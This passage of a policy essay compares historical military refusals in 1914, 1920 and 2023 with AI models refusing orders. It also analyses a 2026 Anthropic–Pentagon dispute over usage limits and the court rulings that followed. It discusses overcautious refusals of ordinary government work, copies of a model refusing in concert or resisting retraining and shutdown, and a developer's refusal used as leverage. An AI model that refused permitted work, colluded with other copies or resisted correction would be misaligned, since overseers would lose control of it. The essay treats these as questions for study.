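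Brigadier-General Hubert Gough put this choice to the officers of his cavalry brigade, based partly at the Curragh camp near Dublin. At 11.35 that night the War Office received a telegram in which Paget reported that Gough and 57 officers preferred dismissal "if ordered North". Later counts put the total at 61 of the brigade's 70 officers. Hansard, the official record of Parliament's debates, reproduces the telegram and also records a minister's confirmation that nobody had ordered them north.

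At this point the officers had demanded nothing. Paget had asked them a question, and they had accepted the penalty he named. The bargaining began when the government wanted them back. Hansard records the account of it that John Seely, the war secretary, gave the Commons on 25 March. Gough told the general in charge of army discipline that he would have gone to Belfast if ordered. He then told Seely that he would obey all lawful orders but had thought the army was about to attack Ulster, and he asked for a written statement to prevent more misunderstandings. The cabinet revised a draft, and Seely then added two paragraphs of his own. In them he said the government retained its right to use troops to maintain order but did not intend to use them to crush political opposition to Home Rule. Gough asked Sir John French, the head of the army, if this meant his brigade would not have to help force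 Home Rule on Ulster. French wrote on the document, "I should read it so."

The assurance lasted two days. Seely conceded to the Commons that an officer appeared to have asked for and obtained conditions, and took the blame himself. The prime minister, Herbert Asquith, repudiated the added paragraphs, and Seely, French and another senior general resigned. On 27 March Asquith read out a new Army Order, recorded in Hansard. It banned superiors from asking soldiers how they would respond to hypothetical orders, and soldiers from asking for assurances about future orders.

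Many people still call this the Curragh mutiny. A letter to The Spectator (1914) argued that nobody had disobeyed an order, since the officers had been given two alternatives and chose one. Finer agreed that their conduct was hard to call unconstitutional, but thought it had put effective pressure on the government. The officers could have done so without disobeying an order. Asquith insisted that he had never planned to attack Ulster. If so, the refusal did not block any policy he wanted, but any minister who later thought of using the army to impose Home Rule knew how these officers had answered.

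The officers' objection was also selective. On the day Seely made his statement, another minister told the Commons that troops had turned out for about twelve labour disputes in seven years, and that he knew of no officer who had resigned over them, according to Hansard. So Gough's officers probably did not object to all use of troops against fellow citizens. They may have thought starting a civil war was different from policing a strike, or they may have sympathised with the unionists. General Sir Charles Fergusson, who persuaded his own doubtful officers to stay, pointed out that they could hardly refuse and then expect their men to obey on strike duty.

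### Berlin, March 1920

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles required Germany to shrink its army and disband the Freikorps, irregular units that the government had used against left-wing revolutionaries. On 29 February 1920 the defence minister, Gustav Noske, ordered a naval brigade of about 5,000 men under Hermann Ehrhardt to disband. General Walther von Lüttwitz defied the order and, according to the archive German History in Documents and Images, demanded new elections and his own appointment as commander-in-chief. He then sent the brigade to Berlin to install Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor.

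Arnold Brecht, a senior civil servant, described that night in a memoir excerpted as *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920* (1966). The rebels gave the cabinet until 7 a.m. on 13 March to accept an ultimatum. Noske asked the assembled generals to fight, and all but one advised against it. According to the centenary article *Reichswehr gegen Reichswehr*, the exception was Walther Reinhardt, who headed the army and was General Hans von Seeckt's superior. Seeckt said that the German army does not shoot at the German army, though Friedmann warns in *Gegen Lüttwitz, Kapp und Co* that this famous line greatly shortens his position. Noske was still willing to ambush the rebels in a park with one company and some machine guns, but the cabinet left for Dresden to avoid capture.

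The generals who refused to fight made no demands of their own, but they declined to stop Lüttwitz, who had. Finer counts failing to defend the government from violence as one way to reach the top two levels of his scale, so a refusal can do the most serious kind of damage even if those who refuse don't bargain.

Only one side observed Seeckt's rule, so it was not neutral in practice. Friedmann notes that Ehrhardt had ordered his men to march on Berlin ready for battle. If no unit will fire on another, whichever unit moves first can take the capital, and the same would be true of AI-run units trained never to fire on their own side. The army's reluctance to fire did not extend to civilians. When strikes and fighting continued in industrial areas after the putsch, the government sent in troops to suppress them.

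Other refusals then defeated Kapp. The Social Democrats called a general strike that cut off Berlin's light, communications and food supply, and most senior officials would not work for him. Brecht took the Chancellery's stamps away in his overcoat so that the rebels could not use them on decrees. When a man accompanied by soldiers with hand grenades asked him to serve Chancellor Kapp, he replied that he had sworn an oath to the constitution and knew only Chancellor Bauer. Kapp gave up on 17 March. These refusals had helped to restore an elected government within days of another group's refusal driving it out of Berlin. Machines that obeyed whoever occupied the Chancellery would have done the work that Brecht refused to do for Kapp.

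*Armed Rebellion Broken*, a newspaper report from the time in Papers Past, says that Noske resigned and that the government planned to try the rebels and many generals for treason. Seeckt benefited from the crisis. Finer recounts that by 1923 Seeckt was commander-in-chief of an army that was governing Germany under a state of emergency.

### Israel, July 2023

In 2023 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's government set out to reduce the power of Israel's Supreme Court. The first bill would stop judges from striking down government decisions as unreasonable. On 21 July more than 1,000 air force reservists said in a letter that they would stop volunteering if the overhaul went ahead, according to Israel Hayom's *IDF assessing situation after over 1,000 air force reservists issue rare protest* (2023). The next day about 10,000 reservists from across the armed forces, including more than 500 pilots,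 said they would also stop unless the government halted the legislation and reached a compromise with the opposition, according to Monash Lens' *Israeli army moves to centre-stage in judicial reform controversy* (2023).

Losing these volunteers mattered because reservists made up a large share of Israel's active pilots and reported for training every week. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) had reported in May that protesting reservists would still fight if war broke out. So, at least at first, they were withholding only training and routine duty.

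Netanyahu replied that in a democracy the military answers to the elected government, not the other way around (Shoval, 2023, *Gallant meets with top brass after reservists' threats*). SpaceWar quotes him as saying that no government could accept "such a dictate" and that a group within the army was threatening to "flip the switch" on Israel's security. He was describing a demand backed by a threat, though he did not use the word "blackmail" in these remarks. David Amsalem, a junior member of his cabinet, called the reservists' protest a mutiny (Lubell, 2023, *Netanyahu's cabinet spars over military reservists' judicial protests*).

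This looks like a linked refusal by the tests applied earlier to the units in the square, because flying a training mission does nothing to weaken a court and the reservists offered to return if the government changed course. They could answer that their service and the bill were connected. Just Security describes their view that they had a social contract with the state to defend a democracy. If the bill ended that democracy, they would be serving a different kind of state, and their objection would be to the service itself. Their willingness to fight in a war fits this argument less well, though it limited the harm they might cause.

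Their case also comes closest to the paradox of blackmail because they were volunteers. A volunteer may normally stop volunteering, and any citizen may ask the government to drop a bill. A conscript who threatened to stop serving unless the government dropped the bill would be threatening to break the law.

Parliament passed the bill on 24 July. By mid-August, protest leaders said thousands of reservists had stopped reporting for duty. Lubell reported that hundreds of pilots and navigators were missing their weekly flights and might no longer qualify for combat by September. The main protest group suspended its campaign when Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October. The reservists had not stopped the law, but the Supreme Court struck it down in January 2024.

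### The three refusals compared

| | Curragh, 1914 | Berlin, 1920 (the generals) | Israel, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a demand? | Not at first; later, a written assurance | No, though the rebels made several | Yes: halt the bill and compromise |
| Was the refusal conditional? | Not at first; Gough then sought terms for returning | No | Yes |
| What did they withhold? | Service against Ulster | Defence of the government against other troops | Volunteer reserve duty |
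| How did they coordinate? | Gough put the choice to his officers | Discussion at an emergency meeting | Open letters and a protest organisation |
| Who called it mutiny or blackmail? | "Mutiny" became a popular name; Finer classed it as pressure | The government planned treason trials for many generals | Amsalem called it mutiny; Netanyahu called it a dictate |
| How did participants answer? | They had disobeyed no order | Soldiers should not shoot fellow soldiers | They had agreed to serve a democracy |
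| What did the government do? | Gave the assurance, then disowned it | Fled, and returned after a general strike | Passed the bill |

These cases suggest that whether a refusal comes with a demand is a poor guide to how much damage it does. The Israeli reservists made the clearest demand and had by far the most signatories, but the government passed its bill, whereas the German generals asked for nothing and their government lost its capital. The damage depended more on whether the government needed the missing service to carry out its decision. Netanyahu did not need pilots to win a vote in parliament, so the reservists could only make passing the bill more damaging. Noske needed soldiers before 7 a.m. and had no others to call. A force that refuses to clear the square resembles the generals because it blocks the operation. Units that leave the border over the decree are more like the reservists,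 although their absence would create a more immediate gap.

### Persuading one another

Human soldiers usually have to persuade one another to refuse, which takes time and can fail. Gough's officers refused almost unanimously, but Fergusson toured his units the next morning and kept them from refusing. In Israel, Israel Hayom's *Dozens of air force vets threaten not to serve if judicial reform* (2023) reported only dozens of veterans threatening not to serve in late June. By 11 July, 300 reservists in cyberwarfare units had made the same threat, and hundreds of retired pilots had backed the protest, according to Israel Hayom's *Defense minister blasts renewed threats to serve, says move could upend military* (2023). The letter from about 10,000 reservists followed eleven days later.

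A government can learn from this kind of growth, because if thousands of people accept an argument they were free to reject, voters may accept it too. Associated Press (2023) described opposition within the military as perhaps the most serious threat to the Israeli legislation, even though huge street protests had gone on for months.

Officials can also read too much into a refusal. In 1914 Paget telegraphed that nearly all the officers of one cavalry regiment were resigning and that he feared the same of another. The War Office assumed Paget's fear was correct and ordered the second regiment's colonel removed before it knew whether the colonel had resigned, as ministers admitted in Hansard. Nor do 10,000 signatures represent 10,000 independent judgements, because soldiers also follow their friends and commanders.

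The number of refusals is even less informative when they come from isolated copies of a model, because one shared disposition can explain them all. A unanimous refusal reflects the model's training and is not evidence that the objection has spread through an army or a country. There is also no period in which someone like Fergusson could win half of the copies back. If copies influence one another, as agents did in Vaid's experiments on cheating, they still start with the same dispositions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people with different backgrounds and politics.

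Asking in advance whether a force would obey an order affects human soldiers and AIs differently. Gough said he would have gone to Belfast if ordered, so Paget's question may have produced a refusal that a plain order would have avoided. Officers who hear such a question can confer, commit themselves and feel bound to one another, which gave the army a reason to ban hypothetical questions in 1914. Testing one copy of an AI in a simulator leaves the other copies unchanged, as long as nobody trains them on the result. Applying the army's ban to AIs would be reckless, because the ministry would then learn of a mass refusal only when it gave the order.

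### Paying a price

Soldiers who refuse orders usually risk something, and Gough's officers were ready to lose their careers. The Opposition leader, Andrew Bonar Law, argued that officers who refused for reasons of conscience should be allowed to resign and keep their pensions, according to Papers Past's *In the House of Commons Further Speeches*. That would have been kinder, but it would also have made their refusal weaker evidence of how strongly they felt.

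Suppose 60 out of 100 officers dislike an order, but only 15 dislike it enough to give up their careers. If officers can refuse without penalty, the government may see 60 refusals and can't tell how many are serious. If refusing means losing their careers, only the 15 refuse, and the government knows that each of them feels strongly. The penalty also discourages people from inventing an objection to win a concession, unless they expect the government to give way before they are punished.

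A refusal is harder to judge when the people refusing risk little, as the German generals did. Fighting the rebels would have been dangerous, while standing aside kept the generals safe that night and left them able to work with whichever side won. Seeckt may sincerely have feared a civil war within the army, but his refusal is weak evidence that he did. Taking a serious risk does not prove that a cause is good, either, since Ehrhardt's men risked prosecution for treason to overthrow an elected government.

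A copy of a model has no salary, pension or career to lose. The government might switch it off or retrain it, but refusing despite that risk would be evidence of sincerity only if the copy had an interest in avoiding those outcomes, and nobody knows how to establish whether it does. Investigators can still use the earlier tests to check whether its objection is consistent, but they cannot infer the strength of the objection from what the machine gave up. If a developer gave up a large military contract to keep a refusal in its model, that would be evidence of the developer's sincerity, but not the machines'.

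## What happened when a government objected to refusals built into an AI?

The closest real case to the mass refusal is a dispute that began in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The refusal that started it came from Anthropic's executives rather than from copies of Claude, and no AI-run force was involved. Even so, officials accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations, and two federal courts had to decide what the government could do in response.

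### Refusal as a check on power

Anthropic had already explained in Claude's constitution why it wants Claude to refuse some requests. Like Forethought, it worries that AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose refusals can stop an illegitimate seizure of power. It therefore asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure needs, and to refuse to help even if Anthropic asks.

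The constitution also restricts how Claude may refuse. As a conscientious objector, Claude can openly decline work it judges seriously wrong. It must not secretly withhold effort, collude with other copies to escape human control, or resist correction, retraining or shutdown. Anthropic recognises that an AI could misuse refusals as leverage, and wants Claude to object to stay out of something rather than to steer the outcome. In the square, these rules would permit an announced refusal but forbid a secret or coordinated one.

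Anthropic ranks support for human oversight above Claude's other values, because training might have given a model bad values without anyone noticing. Oversight here means that people with proper authority can stop the model, not that the model obeys blindly. A government could not make the idle units clear the camp, but it could switch them off and load another model onto them. Units that refuse an order but accept replacement have far less power than units that also resist replacement.

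The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models. Anthropic says some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit the document, so the constitution is an uncertain guide to how a military version of Claude would behave.

### Is the developer making a threat?

If copies refused an order because of this training, they would be applying a policy that Anthropic chose. Anthropic wants coups to fail, not just to keep its own product out of them, and it has published that aim where anyone planning a coup can read it. Nozick treated a consequence as a possible threat if someone arranges it partly to make an act less attractive, and this refusal may well meet that condition.

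A bank does something similar when it puts a time lock on its safe and a notice about the lock on the door. The bank hopes to deter robbers, but it takes nothing they had a right to. Likewise, a leader who gives up the idea of seizing power keeps every lawful power of office. On a moral baseline, Anthropic is therefore deterring people without threatening them.

This defence works only if Claude can recognise which uses of power are illegitimate. Anthropic suggests asking whether someone gained power through a fair process, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they act openly. An elected government that publishes its decree and defends it in court does well on all three tests, so the eviction would not be a seizure of power, though copies might object to it for other reasons. A government that postpones an election during a real emergency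 with a court's approval is harder to classify. For most such questions Anthropic prefers to train judgement instead of fixed rules, and it admits that this makes Claude less predictable, although the Pentagon said it needed predictability.

### Two limits in a contract

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The usage policy for the Pentagon's work allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California explains in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model. An officer who used Claude Gov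 for mass surveillance would have breached the policy, but the model might not have refused.

Claude had refused government users on other occasions. In 2025 the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix the problem, and Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC suspected malice. The record in a second court case describes refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026).

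Anthropic treated the model's refusals at the CDC as a fault and helped remove them, but it later refused to drop two contractual limits that it had no technical means of enforcing. Neither case closely matches the mass refusal. The CDC refusals came from copies of a model, but they look like excessive caution about ordinary work. The contractual limits came from a considered objection, but they bound the customer rather than the machines.

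### The deadline

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate what AI surveillance could do. The reliability argument resembles a manufacturer's safety warning more than a conscientious objection, but Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would contradict its values.

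Officials were also worried that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in an overseas military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or technical. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the use, and officials could not point to anything the company had done to stop it.

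On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who would never hold "veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, he would cut it off from everyone who worked with the Pentagon and designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

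Two days later, Amodei publicly declined, though he accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the military and of putting American lives at risk. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He wrote that American troops would never be "held hostage" by the whims of big technology companies. The Pentagon would have up to six months to phase out Claude.

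### Who was threatening whom?

A commander who relies on an AI needs to know that it will work. If a model stops halfway through an operation, soldiers may die before anyone can resolve a dispute over the contract. Officials also feared that Anthropic would add to its objections. At a court hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

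These are good reasons for an army not to depend on a supplier, and they would apply even if the supplier had never asked for anything. When the Pentagon anticipated a refusal, it stopped using the model, whereas the ministry in the square example called off the eviction.

The charge that Anthropic held the military hostage is stronger, because it implies a demand backed by a threat. The three tests for separating refusals from threats can also apply to a company and a government department, not only to machines.

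| Test | Anthropic's two limits | The Pentagon's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Would they go ahead even if they could not change the other side's mind? | Apparently yes: Anthropic kept the limits and offered to help the Pentagon leave | Unclear: Hegseth carried out his warning, but the Pentagon went on negotiating |
| Do they withhold only what they object to? | Yes: other military uses stayed open | No: Hegseth also told military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic |
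| Do they offer to give way in return for a concession? | No, though Anthropic may have offered to consider exceptions | Yes: in return for accepting "all lawful uses" |
| Result | Refusal | Threat |

The baseline also favours Anthropic. Its two limits had been in force throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude, and in that time the Pentagon had given the company a security clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon was now asking for something new, and Anthropic's refusal still left it with everything its contracts entitled it to.

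The possible exceptions are the best evidence for the government's charge. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That arrangement would have given a private company a say over particular operations, possibly during a crisis, so the word "veto" fits it better than it fits a fixed limit known in advance. Even if Anthropic never refused a request, the Pentagon would have depended on its goodwill, which is what Pettit means by domination. However, being willing to consider an exception is different from being willing to sell one, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to restrict the Pentagon's operational decisions except through the usage policy.

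The Pentagon could have passed all three tests by not buying Claude. A buyer who needs unrestricted software and declines to buy a restricted version is refusing, just as the seller is. Hegseth's deadline went further because it would also affect companies that were not part of the dispute. Lin called Hegseth's order to contractors a secondary boycott, like the dockworkers' refusal to handle Soviet cargo.

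The record makes it hard to accept one defence officials could offer, that the designation was a precaution and they offered to drop it only because Anthropic's agreement would have removed the danger. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Government lawyers later argued that Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract said. If that was the danger, a signed agreement would not have removed it. Berman thinks a blackmailer's offer to drop a threat is evidence of the motive behind it, and the same reasoning counts against the Pentagon.

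Anthropic did not give in. On the common view that coercion has to succeed, the Pentagon tried to coerce Anthropic but failed.

### The ruling in California

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. Judge Lin decided the California case on 27 August. She ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional right to free speech by retaliating against it for its public criticism, and had not given it a chance to respond before acting. She also held that the statute at issue did not apply to Anthropic. That statute concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system.

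By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivering it. According to Lin, Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model that the Pentagon has deployed, and the model does not change by itself. So the company could not have switched Claude off during a battle. To replace the model, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon tests before use. The Pentagon would therefore have had a chance to find any new refusal before using the model, though tests can miss things.

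Lin came closest to addressing coercion when she considered what Trump and Hegseth meant by "strong-arm". She concluded that they were complaining about public pressure, since the private talks had been respectful and Anthropic had offered to help with a handover. Anthropic had a right to apply that pressure because it was speech about a matter of public concern. She did not decide whether refusing to allow the two uses was itself coercive, and she stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

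Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position, criticised the decision. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. He accepts that a company may decline the government's business, but objects to it selling the military a product while keeping some control over it, as a developer would if it sold an army units that refuse evictions.

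### The ruling in Washington

On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, pointed out that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

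The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the judges thought the statute covers what a supplier does to a product, whatever the motive. RedState reports that Judge Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they made no difference. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

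Katsas connected the contractual limits to the model's trained refusals. He wrote, in a passage quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might redesign Claude to prevent uses that the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. Such a redesign could turn a disagreement about one contract clause into a refusal by every copy of the next model. There was no evidence that Anthropic had done this, but a company that trains its values into a model could.

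A test that ignores motive cannot distinguish between the two orders in the square. A developer manipulates its units, in the majority's sense, whether it trains them never to fire on peaceful protesters or never to carry out an eviction. The statute also requires the secretary to find that excluding the product is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. A court could use those requirements to stop a secretary from excluding a model for refusing to commit crimes, but it could not rely on the definition of a risk.

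Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the majority had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended, according to PJ Media. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

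Neither court decided whether a refusal can be coercion. Lin decided that officials had punished a company for its speech, which can be unlawful even if the company's refusal was a mistake. The appeals court decided that the Pentagon could treat Claude as a risk, and a product can be too uncertain for the battlefield even if its maker has wronged no one. The appeals court's ruling therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic held the military hostage, nor does Lin's prove that the two limits were right.

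### Asking for fewer refusals

The Pentagon had meanwhile asked another developer for a model that would seldom refuse. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a contract document, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit, that defines "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the phrase comes from a draft and that it rejected the wording. The Pentagon says no active contract with OpenAI contains the phrase. A government lawyer first told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the statement. The document is therefore good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI agreed to.

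The Pentagon had a legitimate reason to want fewer refusals, since public models turn down many questions that soldiers ordinarily ask. But a refusal rate is a poor measure of whether a model refuses the right things. Suppose a force receives 10,000 orders, of which 10 are manifestly unlawful:

| Model | Unlawful orders refused | Lawful orders refused | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 | 0.1% |
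| B | 0 of 10 | 10 | 0.1% |
| C | 10 of 10 | 200 | 2.1% |

Under a contract that rewarded a low refusal rate, A and B would score equally well, although B would fire on the protesters. B would also score better than C, whose main fault is wasting people's time. Developers who trained a model only to lower the rate might remove the ten refusals that matter along with the 200 that do not. A better contract would list the lawful tasks the model must perform and require a separate test of whether it refuses unlawful ones.

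Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. She also worries about private companies making decisions in warfare that are ultimately the state's responsibility, including decisions about safeguards. Someone who shares both concerns would want public bodies to set the safeguards.

### Replacing the refuser

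Hegseth said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and he was largely right. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies, but not Anthropic, on its classified systems. Hegseth could not easily maintain both that Anthropic was replaceable and that it had a veto, because a veto stops an action even when others are willing to carry it out. Anthropic's refusal only meant that the Pentagon had to find another supplier.

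Replacing Claude still took time. Hegseth allowed up to six months, and his threat to use the Defense Production Act suggests that he thought Claude would be hard to do without. Government agencies also remained interested in Anthropic's later models. Anthropic had some leverage during the handover because it could have made the move slow and painful, but it had offered to make it easier. A developer that wanted to use a refusal to control policy would have little reason to help its customer find a substitute, so the offer is stronger evidence of Anthropic's intentions than anything it said about them.

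The government in the square could be better or worse off than the Pentagon, depending on how quickly it can switch to a model that will carry out the eviction. If it can load one from another supplier onto its 1,000 units overnight, the refusal delays the eviction by a day. If the units work with only one model, or the other models refuse too, the refusal may last for months. A government can therefore limit a developer's power over it by buying machines that can run several models, without making any model more obedient.

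But the same freedom to switch weakens the protection against unlawful orders. Suppose any one of eight models could run the whole force, and each has an independent 90% chance of refusing to fire on the protesters. If the government has only one model available, the chance that it will obey is 10%. If the government can try all eight, the chance that at least one will obey is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. For the eviction, suppose each model has a 50% chance of refusing. The chance that the government cannot get the camp cleared falls from 50% with one model to 0.4% with eight.

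Competition between suppliers thus almost removes the problem of a developer blocking a lawful policy, but it makes a massacre much easier to arrange. These figures may understate the danger, because a government can test the models in advance and buy the one that refuses least, instead of trying them at random.

A contract that permits only lawful uses does not remove this danger. Firing on peaceful protesters is unlawful, so in principle a supplier could accept "all lawful uses" and still train its model to refuse that order. But if the model has to accept an official's assurance that an order is lawful, the law restrains nobody until a court hears the case, which may be long after the shooting. Human soldiers are supposed to refuse a manifestly unlawful order even if an official assures them it is lawful.

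One developer's refusal also protects people only while the government keeps using that developer's model. If the law required every supplier to build in the refusal, it would survive a change of supplier, and no single company would have made the decision. Legislators could plausibly agree on such a rule for orders to shoot peaceful protesters. They would be much less likely to agree on one for court-approved evictions, so a government could still replace a model that refused to carry those out.
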